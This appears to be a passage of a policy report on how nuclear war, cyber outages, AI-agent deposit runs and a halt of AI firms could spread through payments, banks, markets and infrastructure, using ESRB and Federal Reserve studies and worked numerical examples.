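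Several financial centres, including New York, London, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Seoul, are in countries that have nuclear weapons or are under American nuclear protection. The largest clusters of data centres are in Virginia, Beijing and London. Banks now spread their records over more sites than they did in the Cold War, which helps if one city is lost, but much less if the war also takes down the power and telecommunications that link the surviving sites.

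The importer's bank may also lose access to its own money abroad. Suppose it is the bank from the earlier examples, whose assets exceed its liabilities by $10 million, and that $8 million of its assets is money held at foreign banks. If a government at war has frozen the money, the bank is still solvent but short of cash until the freeze ends. If the money is gone for good, the bank has only $2 million of capital left. It may be months before anyone knows which is true. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so even a central bank cannot count on reaching its foreign assets in a war. A neutral country could lose access without anyone meaning to punish it, because the firm that holds its bonds is in a country that has stopped all payments abroad.

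Selling other assets to raise cash would be difficult because stock exchanges would probably close and few buyers would know what anything was worth. A pension fund that held American shares would still owe its members that month's pensions.

Shipping the medicine also depends on insurance. Standard war-risk policies for ships end automatically after any hostile nuclear detonation, wherever the ship is. Without cover, a shipowner risks losing the vessel and may breach the terms of its loan, and a bank that has guaranteed payment for the cargo may refuse the paperwork. The cargo could then stay on the quay even if the ship, the port and the medicine were all intact. A government could get it moving by insuring ships itself, since the obstacle is the lack of a promise to cover losses.

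### Cold War plans for money

American officials prepared for some of this. From 1969 the Federal Reserve ran a bunker in a hillside at Culpeper, Virginia. Brookings' *The Federal Reserve's Communications and Records Center, Culpeper, Virginia* reports that until 1988 the bunker held several billion dollars in shrink-wrapped notes to restock the country east of the Mississippi after an attack. FAS's *Mount Pony* puts the store at $1 billion. Roughly 150 million people lived in that area, so $1 billion was about $7 per person and $4 billion would have been about $27. Either sum could have restarted small purchases but not replaced people's bank deposits.

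The Federal Reserve's *Culpeper Switch* (1975) describes how equipment in the same bunker relayed everyday transfers of money and government bonds between banks across the country. Staff therefore used the protected system every working day and would have noticed if it broke, which is a better test than an annual drill. But this also meant that all the country's electronic transfers depended on one site.

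Emergency banking rules required a bank that lost its offices to set up temporary quarters if it could, and a bank that had suspended operations to resume them as soon as the cause had passed. The rules also covered loans from the Federal Reserve. Requiring banks to reopen was sensible, but a bank that had lost most of its borrowers would have been insolvent when it reopened.

Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, reviewed three decades of American research for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Much more of that research concerned factories than money. One government project on civil defence made 263 recommendations, and a critic could find only one that concerned legal and economic organization. Several researchers proposed a new currency, "blue money", which the government would print in advance and exchange for old notes at a rate low enough to prevent a surge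 in prices. Others wanted to back the currency with gold, petrol or food so that people would trust it. A currency exchangeable for food would probably win trust fastest, but the government would first have to own the food.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked on disasters at the RAND Corporation. His *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* (1955) argued that the social and political consequences of heavy bombing might outweigh the material ones, because useful resources could go unused. He then surveyed historical disasters for the US Air Force and concluded in *Economic Recovery* (1965) that the record does not justify pessimism about eventual recovery from a nuclear war, though he expected a period of privation. Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) quotes his later view that history does not support the popular picture of survivors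 regressing to savagery.

Hirshleifer's overview for Econlib describes the air raids on Hamburg in the summer of 1943, which destroyed about half of the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3 percent of those at risk. The central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had regained 80 percent of its former productivity. But the rest of Germany was there to take in Hamburg's evacuees and accept its money. Hirshleifer distinguished disasters like this, in which the wider society can support the stricken area, from those that threaten the whole society. Hamburg is therefore good evidence for the limited strike but weak evidence for anything larger. In the larger disasters, he found, the most vulnerable link was the exchange of food for manufactured goods between the countryside and the cities, which depends on money.

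### Who bears the loss

Insurers commonly exclude nuclear war from their policies, so the owner of a destroyed factory would receive no payout but would still owe the bank for the loan that financed it, and the bank would still owe its depositors. The Cold War planners recognized that debts remain after the assets behind them are destroyed, and that somebody must decide who bears the loss.

Suppose a region has two factories, each worth $10 million. Each owner put in $4 million and borrowed $6 million from the same bank, which owes its depositors $11 million and has $1 million of its own capital. A weapon destroys one factory. People still hold claims worth $20 million, but only $10 million of real assets is left. The table shows what each group gets under different rules, in millions of dollars at pre-attack prices.

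| Rule | Owner of destroyed factory | Owner of surviving factory | Bank's shareholders | Depositors | Taxpayers owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Existing contracts stand | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Everyone loses half | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Government bonds replace the factory | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| The same bonds, then prices double | 2 | 7 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

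If existing contracts stand, the bank fails and its depositors lose $5 million. The factory that the weapon left undamaged may then have to stop work because it can no longer borrow from the bank to buy materials.

The Federal Reserve proposed an Asset Validation Equalization Corporation, which would have given owners government bonds to replace what they had lost. Everyone in the example would be solvent on paper, but the region would still have only one factory and taxpayers would owe $10 million, so the scheme postpones deciding who loses. A cheaper version would give $5 million of bonds to the bank alone, which would save the depositors but leave the bank's shareholders and the owner of the destroyed factory with nothing.

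The economist Sidney Winter suggested rapid inflation, which shrinks the real value of old debts. It would help a firm that still had something to sell. If the damaged factory were worth $4 million instead of nothing, a 50 percent rise in prices would lift its value to $6 million, enough to cover its loan. But inflation does not help a borrower with no assets or income, and it reduces depositors' purchasing power. It can also reward luck, as in the last row of the table, where the owner of the surviving factory ends up richer than before the attack because the factory keeps its real value while the debt on it halves. Winter replied that the destruction would already have been so unfair that the two kinds of unfairness might partly cancel out, but in the example they add to each other. He also favoured taxing surviving assets instead of later income, which would recover some of the owner's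 gain without discouraging people from working.

Another researcher, George Quester, rejected cancelling all debts because that would ruin people who lived on the interest and destroy confidence in future loans. Hirshleifer wanted to free production from "the dead weight of past claims", even at the cost of some unfairness. A government could partly meet both aims by guaranteeing modest deposits in full and sharing the remaining losses among larger claims, but it would have to fund the guarantee. In the example, even seizing the whole surviving factory would raise only $10 million, $1 million less than the depositors are owed.

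Several researchers in Hill's review wanted the government to choose a rule for sharing losses before any attack, because taxes, new money and emergency loans all depend on it. After an attack, each owner would know which rule favoured them, and those with surviving factories would have the most to bargain with. Quester also proposed storing copies of property titles in protected vaults, since no such rule can work if nobody can prove what they owned.

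## Tracing the damage through payments, banks and markets

A bank may be unable to pay because a nuclear strike has destroyed its head office, a pandemic has emptied its settlement desk, or a hacker has forced its supplier to shut down. The damage then spreads in much the same way in each case. This section follows the supplier failure described earlier, in which banks holding 30 percent of a country's accounts go offline on a Monday with every balance still correct. About half of all payments fail immediately, according to the earlier formula. Whether the other half go through depends on the banks that still work and on their customers.

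Several banks can stop working at once without an attack. In October 2026, an outage at Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other firms, caused problems for customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut, according to *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026).

AI may make such coincidences more common. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the ESRB said it had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. According to its *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), one reason is that AI models may find software flaws faster than banks can test the repairs. A bank may then have to choose between leaving a known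 flaw open and installing an update that could itself cause an outage. Banks that use the same software would face that choice in the same week. The ESRB attached no probability to "severe", so the rating is evidence of growing concern among regulators but doesn't help estimate how often such failures will happen.

| Stage | What stops | Who runs short of money | What would halt the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
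| First hours | Payments from the offline banks | Banks waiting for those payments | Quick word on which banks are offline, and central bank loans |
| First days | Wages and shopping for the offline banks' customers | Those customers, and working banks whose depositors leave | Evidence that the working banks are sound, and loans against good collateral |
| First weeks | Trade credit, new loans and some trading | Investors who have borrowed, firms whose suppliers want cash, insurers | Central bank purchases, and more time to meet margin calls |
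| Later | Repayment of old loans | Banks and governments | Postponed repayments, and public money for banks |

### The first hours: money gets stuck

A bank that cannot send payments can often still receive them. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, adds money to the recipient's balance even if the recipient's computers are down. Money therefore builds up at the offline bank.

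Suppose bank A is offline. Bank B starts the day with $20 million in reserves. It is due to pay $50 million to A and $30 million to bank C, and expects $60 million from A and $20 million from C. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how B ends the day if C pays as usual.

| What happens | B pays A | B pays C | B receives | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 50 | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| A is offline and B pays as usual | 50 | 30 | 20 | −40 |
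| A is offline and B stops paying A | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| A is offline and B stops paying everyone | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

If B knows that A is the problem, it can stop paying A, meet its other obligations and end the day with money to spare. If B knows only that money is missing, its safest choice is to pay nobody. C then lacks $30 million it was counting on, and may stop its own payments. Economists call this liquidity hoarding, and the economics blog Money and Banking notes that this makes sense for each bank but destabilizes the system.

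In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated how far the shortage would spread. They started with the Fedwire payments that banks made in 2018. For each day, they removed every payment sent by one of the five most active banks and left all other payments unchanged. They counted another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves were more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days, a drop well outside its usual daily swings.

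On average, only 6 percent of banks became impaired, but they were mostly large and held 38 percent of all bank assets, not counting the bank that had stopped paying. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), lowers that share to 31 percent. The economists also modelled a case closer to the example here, the failure of a technology supplier that serves several large and medium-sized banks. The impaired banks, including the supplier's own clients, then held an average of 60 percent of bank assets.

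An "impaired" bank has unusually low reserves but may still be able to pay everyone. The simulation assumes that the central bank does nothing, so it measures how much help the banks would need. If the large bank stays offline for five days, the total shortfall rises from $122 billion to $1 trillion, and 37 percent of banks run out of reserves. A trillion dollars was more than 20 percent of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet in 2018. The Federal Reserve can create that much, as its bond purchases in 2020 showed, but it would have to start lending within a day or two.

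In a second simulation, each bank hoarded reserves by stopping payments for the rest of the day once its net outflow passed its 2018 peak. This barely changed the number of impaired banks, because a bank that stops paying protects its own reserves but reduces those of other banks. On average, the hoarding banks held back payments worth about three-quarters of a day's US output. This was only about 2 percent of normal traffic on Fedwire, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day in 2018, roughly 34 times daily output. Most of the withheld money was moving between banks, and staff might be able to handle those payments through backup systems because they are few and large.

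Banks hoarded money after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged buildings and communications in New York's financial district. Duffie and Younger (2019), in *Cyber Runs*, cite research showing that some banks built up money they could not send, while others held on to theirs because they did not know what they would receive. The Federal Reserve lent heavily. It had also done so in 1985, when it lent the Bank of New York $23 billion after a software failure left the bank unable to deliver securities it had promised. These cases are good evidence that a central bank can get banks through the first hours of an outage. In both, however, the cause was obvious or quickly found, and nobody had reason to suspect that an intruder had altered the banks' books.

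### The first days: when banks become unwilling to pay

By Tuesday or Wednesday, the shortage prevents customers of the offline banks from buying food by card and employers who bank there from paying wages. Few countries have a substitute ready. In a survey of 25 central banks, 92 percent said that offline ways to pay were unavailable or limited (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*).

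At this point, the outage can still remain a technical problem. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) explains how it could become a financial crisis. The report divides an incident into the circumstances before it, the initial shock, the amplification and, if the system can no longer absorb the damage, a systemic event. Broken operations, lost confidence and financial losses can each amplify the shock and set off the others.

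One of the ESRB's invented scenarios starts with a faulty software update at a large bank. The day's payments fail to load, the backlog grows, and customers don't know whether their wages have arrived. People on social media blame hackers, and the bank cannot refute this because its technicians haven't found the cause. Customers of other banks begin to withdraw money, and foreign lenders charge every bank in the country more because they cannot tell which ones are safe.

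The ESRB distinguishes between banks that are unable to lend to each other and banks that are unwilling to. Banks that trust each other can agree payments by telephone and settle later if their computers cannot connect. This doesn't help if one bank suspects that the other's books are wrong or that it faces huge losses. The ESRB concludes that even an outage across much of the financial system need not become a crisis while banks still trust each other.

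These are constructed scenarios, and the ESRB did not estimate how long they would take. It also found that, up to 2020, no cyber incident had caused a systemic crisis. Still, the Chase outage in November 2026 is consistent with the ESRB's account. The bank announced the same day that the cause was not a cyberattack (Hays Post, *New details*, 2026), and it had restored normal processing by 17 November (Outlook India, *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, 2026). Rumours had little time to spread before the service came back, but they would have much longer in a five-week outage.

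### Doubt about whose records are right

In the supplier failure every balance is correct, but nobody outside the offline banks can see that. The banks themselves may not be sure for a while, because intruders often go unnoticed for a long time. Money and Banking cites a security company's figures for 2019, in which a fifth of attacks went undetected for 300 days or more. Few of those attacks can have involved changes to bank balances, but a bank that finds an intruder has to consider how long the intruder has had access.

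At the rate in the earlier example of altered records, a thousand clerks would need more than 37 weeks to check 300 days of transactions. During that time, other banks could reasonably refuse to treat the bank's figures as final.

A single clean copy of the data can end doubt about the records. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk. According to the ESRB, Maersk seems to have recovered its data only because one server happened to be offline at the time. NotPetya also hit several Ukrainian banks and the country's central bank, but no major financial institution elsewhere.

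Without a clean copy of the records, a missing payment may become a permanent loss. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated what would happen if the payments a large bank failed to send in one day never arrived. For the worst-hit twentieth of impaired banks, the missing money would equal at least 37 percent of their core capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Assuming the payments never arrive is extreme, because each recipient would have its own evidence of what it was owed and could go to court. But a bank that expects years of court cases may cut its lending long before they are decided.

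### Who runs, and how fast

If a bank goes offline, a run would hit the banks that still work, because the offline bank cannot pay out withdrawals. Customers of the working banks have seen other people lose access to their money and may want to move their own while they can.

Duffie and Younger call this a cyber run. They worry most about companies and investment funds, which hold large uninsured deposits and need them for wages and other daily payments. A company might stay with its longtime bank through rumours of bad loans, but it has less reason to stay if it fears it won't be able to pay its staff. The fear can also spread to banks with no fault. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, most of the money that investors pulled out of money market funds came from funds with no significant exposure to Lehman.

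Duffie and Younger examined 12 large US institutions with about $2.8 trillion of large deposits in 2018. Regulators required these banks to hold enough liquid assets for a 30-day run in which 25 to 40 percent of those deposits left, depending on their type. Duffie and Younger tested losses of 50 and 75 percent. Together, the banks had liquid assets equal to 78 percent of the deposits at risk, but only about a third of those assets were central bank reserves that they could use at once. A typical large bank survived the 50 percent run. In the 75 percent run it had a moderate shortfall, which it could cover by borrowing against its bonds.

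This is reassuring about the amount of money but less so about the timing. Younger worked for JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks in the sample, but the method is open to inspection, and both economists call their assumptions crude. The greater weakness is that even the severe run they modelled took 30 days. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, a quarter of its deposits. By the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion, which brought the two-day total to about 85 percent of deposits, and regulators closed the bank.

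Silicon Valley Bank was unusual because its customers were mostly technology companies that knew one another, and insurance covered very little of their money. A bank with millions of insured households would probably lose deposits far more slowly. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse is still strong evidence that customers who have phones and share a worry can empty a bank faster than in the severe case in *Cyber Runs*.

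Many companies that withdraw their deposits would move the money into money market funds that hold government debt. These funds are safe and can grow very large, but they have no direct connection to the payment system and cannot borrow from the Federal Reserve during the day. Duffie and Younger doubt that the funds could handle payrolls and other daily payments on short notice, so a company could keep all its money safe and still be unable to pay its staff.

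### A run started by AI agents

Mills reported an economist's suggestion that AI agents could move their users' money to accounts with higher interest. That would extend fast runs to ordinary households. Banks rely on most people not bothering to move their savings. A household with $10,000 could earn $300 more a year at a rate 3 percentage points higher, but many never get round to filling in the forms, which an agent could do for them.

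If agents manage 30 percent of a bank's household deposits and move two-thirds of that money in the same week, the bank loses 20 percent of its household deposits. The liquidity rule that Duffie and Younger describe assumes a loss of only 3 percent of stable household deposits over 30 days. If many of the agents ran on the same model, they might react to news of an outage in the same way at the same moment.

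Nobody has seen this happen, and there are good reasons to doubt it would happen soon. An agent needs access to the account, and Mills reports that JPMorgan Chase and other banks have taken steps to block agents. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, proposed an interim step of letting agents read accounts but not move money. Banks can also limit daily transfers or raise their own interest rates. This scenario is worth including in a bank's stress test, but not yet in an estimate of how likely a run is.

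### One bank under pressure

A run can turn a bank's shortage of cash into a loss. For example, a bank might have $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in loans, and owe depositors $92 billion, which leaves $8 billion of equity, the owners' money. If depositors withdraw more than the bank has in cash, it has to sell loans quickly, in this example for 15 percent less than their value on its books.

If 20 percent of deposits leave, the bank has to pay out 18.4. It uses its 10 in cash and needs another 8.4:

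Loans sold = 8.4 ÷ 0.85 = 9.9

Loss = 9.9 − 8.4 = 1.5

| Deposits that leave | Paid out | Loans sold | Loss | Equity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 40% | 36.8 | 31.5 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 55.2 | 53.2 | 8.0 | 0 |

The bank can survive the loss of more than half its deposits, as long as everyone accepts that its remaining loans are worth their full value. If it must value all its loans at the price it got for the ones it sold, it immediately becomes insolvent. The 90 in loans become 76.5, total assets fall to 86.5, and the bank still owes 92. Any discount above 8.9 percent would make it insolvent, because 8.9 percent of 90 is all of its equity.

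Accounting rules often let a bank value a loan at close to its original amount if the bank plans to hold it until the borrower repays. But depositors can estimate for themselves what the bank's assets are worth. The day before the run, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers could see that it still held many more bonds that had fallen in value for the same reason.

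Forced sales also spread the damage to banks that have lost no deposits. If several banks sell similar loans in the same week, the price falls further, and anyone who has to value loans like them at market prices records a loss too.

### What a central bank loan does

A central bank can make the sale unnecessary by lending the bank in the example the 8.4 it needs to pay its departing depositors. The central bank takes some of the bank's loans as collateral, which it can keep if the bank doesn't repay. To protect itself, it lends less than the collateral is worth. If it lends 75 for every 100 of collateral, the bank must pledge 11.2 of loans. At 5 percent interest, borrowing 8.4 for two weeks costs the bank about 0.016, roughly a hundredth of the 1.5 it would have lost by selling.

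If the bank pledges all 90 of its loans, it can borrow 67.5. With its 10 in cash, it can pay out 77.5, or 84 percent of its deposits. Many depositors would stop withdrawing once they knew this, so the bank might never need to borrow so much. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve offered to lend banks the full face value of their government bonds and similar securities, even though the market price was lower. The bank in the example could borrow 90 on those terms and repay all its depositors.

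All of this depends on records that show the central bank which loans the bank owns, how much the borrowers still owe and whether the bank has already pledged the loans to somebody else. Suppose an intruder has damaged the loan files and the bank can prove only a third of its loans. It can borrow 22.5, which together with its 10 in cash covers 35 percent of deposits. A run on 40 percent of deposits would leave it 4.3 short. If it can prove none of its loans, it has only the cash, which covers 11 percent.

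The ESRB describes a scenario in which a bank's account balances appear to be permanently lost. Emergency lending is based on the assumptions that the disruption is temporary and the bank is solvent, but nobody can confirm either in this scenario. If the damage extends to the systems that manage collateral, the bank cannot pledge even perfectly good assets.

A central bank could risk lending anyway. The bank needs 26.8 in a 40 percent run, and lending that amount against its entire loan book of 90 would be safe if the loans turned out to be worth even 30 percent of their recorded value. That is a strong case for lending generously when the files are damaged but the loans and the central bank's legal claim to them are real. But as Eisenbach and colleagues point out, fresh money cannot settle how a bank should divide payments among its customers when the customer records are wrong.

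They suggest temporarily closing banks in such a case, to give staff time to repair the records, and pausing liquidity rules that a damaged bank could not meet. Regulators could also certify that the main working banks are unaffected. This would probably calm depositors if it were true and the regulator had checked. If a certified bank then failed, depositors would be unlikely to believe the next certificate.

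### The first weeks: margin calls and forced sales

The shortage reaches markets when investors need cash and cannot get it from their banks. Many of them have borrowed to buy shares or bonds. If prices fall, the lender makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral to keep the loan safe.

Take a fund that owns $100 million of shares and has borrowed $60 million against them. The lender wants the loan to stay at or below 70 percent of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 30 percent, they are worth $70 million, and the most the fund may owe is $49 million. It has to find $11 million. In normal times it would send the money from its bank account that afternoon. If the account is at an offline bank, it has to sell shares and use the proceeds to repay the loan. Selling $11 million of shares isn't enough, because each sale also shrinks the collateral:

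60 − *x* = 0.7 × (70 − *x*), so *x* = 36.7

The fund has to sell $36.7 million of shares, more than half of what it has left, because it cannot access $11 million in its own account. Its sales push prices down and lead to margin calls for other investors.

Much trading passes through clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral from both. In a European Systemic Risk Board scenario, a bank whose systems are down cannot meet a clearing house's margin call, a demand for more collateral. The clearing house may then have to treat the bank as in default and sell its positions, even if the bank has more than enough assets to pay. A short grace period would avoid that sale but leave the clearing house unprotected if the bank turned out to be insolvent.

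Bad information could start the same sequence. In another ESRB scenario, false prices circulate in commodity markets, so traders stop trading, prices drop, and automatic orders sell into the falling market. The ESRB thought this might close some markets for days and bankrupt trading firms, but was unlikely by itself to threaten the whole financial system. That seems right, since regulators can halt trading in a market for several days with much less harm than stopping card payments would cause.

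### If the AI industry stops

An AI disaster would add a shock of its own. If the authorities suspected that an advanced model had caused the outage, they might order AI companies to stop running similar models while they investigated. The companies would lose most of their income, and their shares would fall.

If AI companies make up 30 percent of a pension fund's shares and lose half their value, the fund loses 15 percent of its share portfolio. This direct loss hurts savers, but it doesn't stop anyone's payments. The Nasdaq, an American share index full of technology companies, fell by almost 80 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, but the banking system avoided a crisis. Investors had bought most of those shares with their own money, so most of the losses didn't spread beyond them.

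An AI crash would be more dangerous for banks if borrowed money had paid for more of the boom. A company that has borrowed $10 billion at 7 percent to build data centres owes $700 million a year in interest, whether or not it is allowed to switch them on. If it cannot pay, its lenders lose money, and any banks among them lose it just as their depositors are leaving. The lenders may also include insurers and private funds. Investors who used AI shares as collateral would receive margin calls like the one above and might have to sell other shares and bonds to meet them.

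How much AI companies and their shareholders have borrowed, and from whom, therefore matters more to a planner than how far the shares might fall. The length of the halt matters too. A company with three months of cash can survive a six-week investigation, and its shares would probably recover part of their losses when the authorities let it restart.

### Credit, insurance and public money

Businesses feel the shortage most through trade credit. Suppose a wholesaler sells $1 million of goods a week and gives shops four weeks to pay, so they owe it $4 million at any time. If the shops cannot make any payments for three weeks and the wholesaler keeps delivering, they will owe it $7 million. The wholesaler has to find the extra $3 million to pay its own suppliers. If it has an unused credit line at a working bank, it will borrow from that, as many companies did in March 2020. Otherwise, it will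 ask for payment on delivery, which its customers cannot make.

The working banks may be reluctant to lend. Each new loan uses up reserves that they want to keep in case of a run, and they cannot easily tell a sound firm whose money is stuck from one that was already failing. A government could guarantee part of such loans. Some of the loans would go to firms that would have failed anyway, but refusing them all would bankrupt healthy firms too.

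Some firms would claim on their insurance. Insurance works well when only a few customers claim in any one year, but an outage would lead many to claim at once. An insurer with 1,000 business customers might expect 20 claims of $1 million each in a normal year and hold $60 million in case of a worse one. If a fifth of its customers claimed $1 million each for the same outage, it would owe $200 million. To raise the money, it would sell bonds while others were selling too.

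Insurers often limit this danger to themselves by imposing a waiting period or excluding widespread infrastructure failures. That keeps the insurer solvent but leaves customers with the loss. A grocer who thinks the policy covers a payments outage should read the exclusions now, because the bank may also be counting on the insurance when it decides whether to lend.

The government would be the last to run short of money. It would collect less tax, partly because taxpayers at offline banks could not pay, and more people would need support. Deposit insurance would not help customers of offline banks at first, because an offline bank with correct records and enough assets hasn't failed. If the government lent $200 a week to each of five million people who could not reach their accounts, five weeks would cost $5 billion. A rich country can easily borrow that much. Rescuing banks would cost far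 more, and the government would have to sell new bonds while insurers and investment funds were selling the bonds they held. The central bank could buy bonds, as central banks did in 2020, if the settlement systems for them still worked.

### Later: the banks reopen and the losses appear

Reconnecting the banks creates a new danger. Customers will have been unable to withdraw anything for weeks, and many will want to on the first day. An offline bank may have built up large reserves because it received payments it could not pass on, but it owes most of that money to other banks and their customers. If it sends the whole backlog of payments on the first morning, it may have little left for withdrawals. The central bank should therefore have a loan ready before the reopening, even if the bank appears to have ample reserves.

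By then some borrowers will have failed. Not every firm that lost five weeks of sales can catch up, and workers who lost their jobs stop paying their mortgages. The bank then has a solvency problem, which a central bank loan cannot fix.

The bank in the example has 90 in loans and 8 in equity. If it recovers half of each failed loan, it becomes insolvent when nearly 18 percent of its loans fail. If it has already lost 4.7 by selling loans in a 40 percent run, it has 3.3 in equity and 58.5 in loans left, and it becomes insolvent when about 11 percent of the remaining loans fail. A central bank loan in the first week therefore keeps the bank open and also preserves equity that it will need months later.

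The authorities can also reduce the number of loans that fail. Many borrowers who missed a payment had the money but no way to send it. A government could order banks to treat payments missed during the outage as postponed and charge no penalties. The banks would then receive less cash for several weeks, so the order would work only if the central bank lent them the difference. The order would also make it harder to tell which borrowers were ruined, so banks might stop lending to all of them.

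## Testing whether physical infrastructure would keep working

Infrastructure can survive a financial collapse undamaged and still stop working. A power station needs fuel, spare parts and staff, which normally have to be paid for every month. While the banks are closed, somebody has to supply the fuel on trust. The planning case assumes that surviving infrastructure would keep working, and that assumption needs testing.

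### What each service has to buy

A service that cannot pay may still get what it needs if its supplier accepts a promise of later payment, or if the government guarantees the invoice or orders the delivery. The table gives rough figures for a rich country, though stocks vary widely between sites. The battery life for telecommunications comes from INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, which adds that the most important mobile sites in Portugal also have diesel generators.

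| Service | What it must keep buying | How long stocks commonly last | Can it run without immediate payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Fuel, parts, repair crews | Almost nothing on site at many gas plants, weeks at coal plants, a year or more at nuclear plants | Yes, if the fuel is domestic |
| Water | Treatment chemicals, electricity, pump parts | Days to weeks of chemicals | Yes, because it has few suppliers |
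| Food | Daily deliveries, packaging, diesel, fertiliser | A few days in shops, longer in warehouses | Only partly, because customers need a way to pay too |
| Fuel | Crude oil, tanker drivers, electricity for pumps | Days at filling stations, about 90 days of imports in many national reserves | Yes, while the reserves last |
| Telecommunications | Electricity, equipment, software support | Two to eight hours of battery power at a mobile site | Yes, for weeks, if the power stays on |

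Electricity companies are used to waiting for money, since most customers pay after using the power. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants need no fuel. The most likely early problem is legal, because a company that buys power in a wholesale market usually has to post collateral, and the market operator can suspend it for missing a payment. A regulator could prevent that by waiving the rule until the banks reopen, which would require no fuel or equipment.

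Food is the hardest to supply on promises of payment because it passes through thousands of firms to millions of shoppers, whereas a government can telephone the few companies that run its gas pipelines. Losing trade would also cut off fertiliser, making food much harder to grow, according to Existential Crunch's *Trade collapse*. A farmer who cannot buy fertiliser during the few weeks when crops need it will harvest less months later, perhaps after the banks have reopened.

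### Korowicz's case for a fast collapse

The physicist David Korowicz argued in 2012 that a banking collapse would bring down the rest of the economy within weeks. Resilience's *Trade Off* (2012) is his own overview of the study, and Friedemann, in *Korowicz*, reproduces about half of the text. In his scenario several eurozone countries default in disorder, which sets off a banking crisis around the world. The damage then spreads as follows:

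1. In the first days, banks close and card payments stop. People with cash stock up, and shops, pharmacies and filling stations sell out. They cannot reorder because they cannot pay, so a food crisis begins.
2. Banks stop issuing letters of credit, which are promises to pay an exporter once the goods are on their way. Imports dry up.
3. After a week, almost all businesses in the worst-hit countries have closed. Factories elsewhere begin to stop because parts no longer arrive.
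4. Firms that have stopped producing cannot repay their loans. Banks grow weaker and lend even less, which stops more firms.
5. After perhaps ten days the process becomes very hard to halt, and after three weeks it may be irreversible.

Korowicz expects the damage to accelerate. Inventories cushion the first days and then run out, each failed firm makes the next failure more likely, and firms that might have recovered go bankrupt. A chip or drug factory can also take weeks to resume production, even when everything around it works.

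He expects the electricity grid to outlast the banks, because running it does not depend on payments going through in real time. But he also describes a slower danger, a spiral of falling demand and rising prices. Suppose a grid company takes in and spends $100 million a year, and $80 million of its costs are fixed. If customers use 20 percent less power, its revenue falls to $80 million but its costs fall only to $96 million. To cover them it would have to raise prices by 20 percent, which would drive away more customers. In this example a $16 million subsidy would stop the spiral, so the spiral is a much greater threat to a country whose government has also run out of money than to one whose banks are closed for five weeks.

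Much of his argument depends on how easily firms can replace a missing input. If a factory needs *n* inputs, and each arrives with probability *p*, then:

Chance that the factory can run = *p*ⁿ

If the factory needs 100 inputs and each arrives 99 percent of the time, it can run 37 percent of the time. If it can find a substitute for nine out of ten missing inputs, each input is available 99.9 percent of the time and the factory can run 90 percent of the time.

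The economist Mancur Olson studied why wartime blockades and bombing had failed to make enemy economies collapse. According to Naked Capitalism's *Economic Warfare*, he concluded that no particular good is essential, because people can generally find many ways to serve each essential use. Calvó López and Golub add in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* that a whole economy has more ways to substitute than any single company. Their example is Germany, which had to manage without most of its Russian gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

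This is good evidence that Korowicz underestimates how well economies cope with physical shortages. It is weaker evidence about a payments failure, because Germany could still pay for gas from elsewhere, though often at very high prices. A bakery that loses its flour supplier can normally buy from another one. If its bank is offline, however, the bakery needs credit, and a new supplier that doesn't know the baker has little reason to offer it.

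Later research supports the loop in which failing firms weaken banks. Complexity Science Hub's *Supply Chain Crises Increase Banks' Credit Risks by 70%* reports that in 1,001 simulated scenarios based on the COVID-19 shock, disrupted supply chains made contagion between banks 70 percent worse. *Estimating the impact of supply chain network contagion on financial stability* uses records of practically all supply links between Hungarian firms and of the firms' bank loans. It finds that a small fraction of firms could each put up to 22 percent of the banking system's equity at risk, mostly because their failure would bring down other firms. That figure assumes banks recover nothing from failed loans. Both studies examine damage spreading from firms to banks, so they don't test how quickly firms would stop operating if banks closed.

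Korowicz's timings come from simple modelling, and his forecast has held up poorly. He expected excessive debt and a peak in oil production to cause a catastrophic shock within the decade, but the eurozone held together. The Seneca Effect's *Collapse Revisited*, by a writer usually called a catastrophist, now rates a collapse of energy supply as a low risk and calls globalization "remarkably resilient", at least so far. Korowicz was wrong about the trigger, but a different one could still set off the steps he describes.

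### Orders, credit and unpaid work

The obvious reply to Korowicz is that people would not let the food rot. Governments can order deliveries, suppliers can wait for their money, and staff can work for a while without pay.

Korowicz doubts that governments could act in time. He thinks that without serious planning they could not even open emergency feeding stations for weeks, and that a central bank forced to print unlimited money would destroy confidence in the currency. The objection about money is much weaker in the planning case, at least at first. The banks in his scenario are insolvent, but a bank that is offline with correct records can repay the government once it reopens, so a guarantee would mostly cover a delay.

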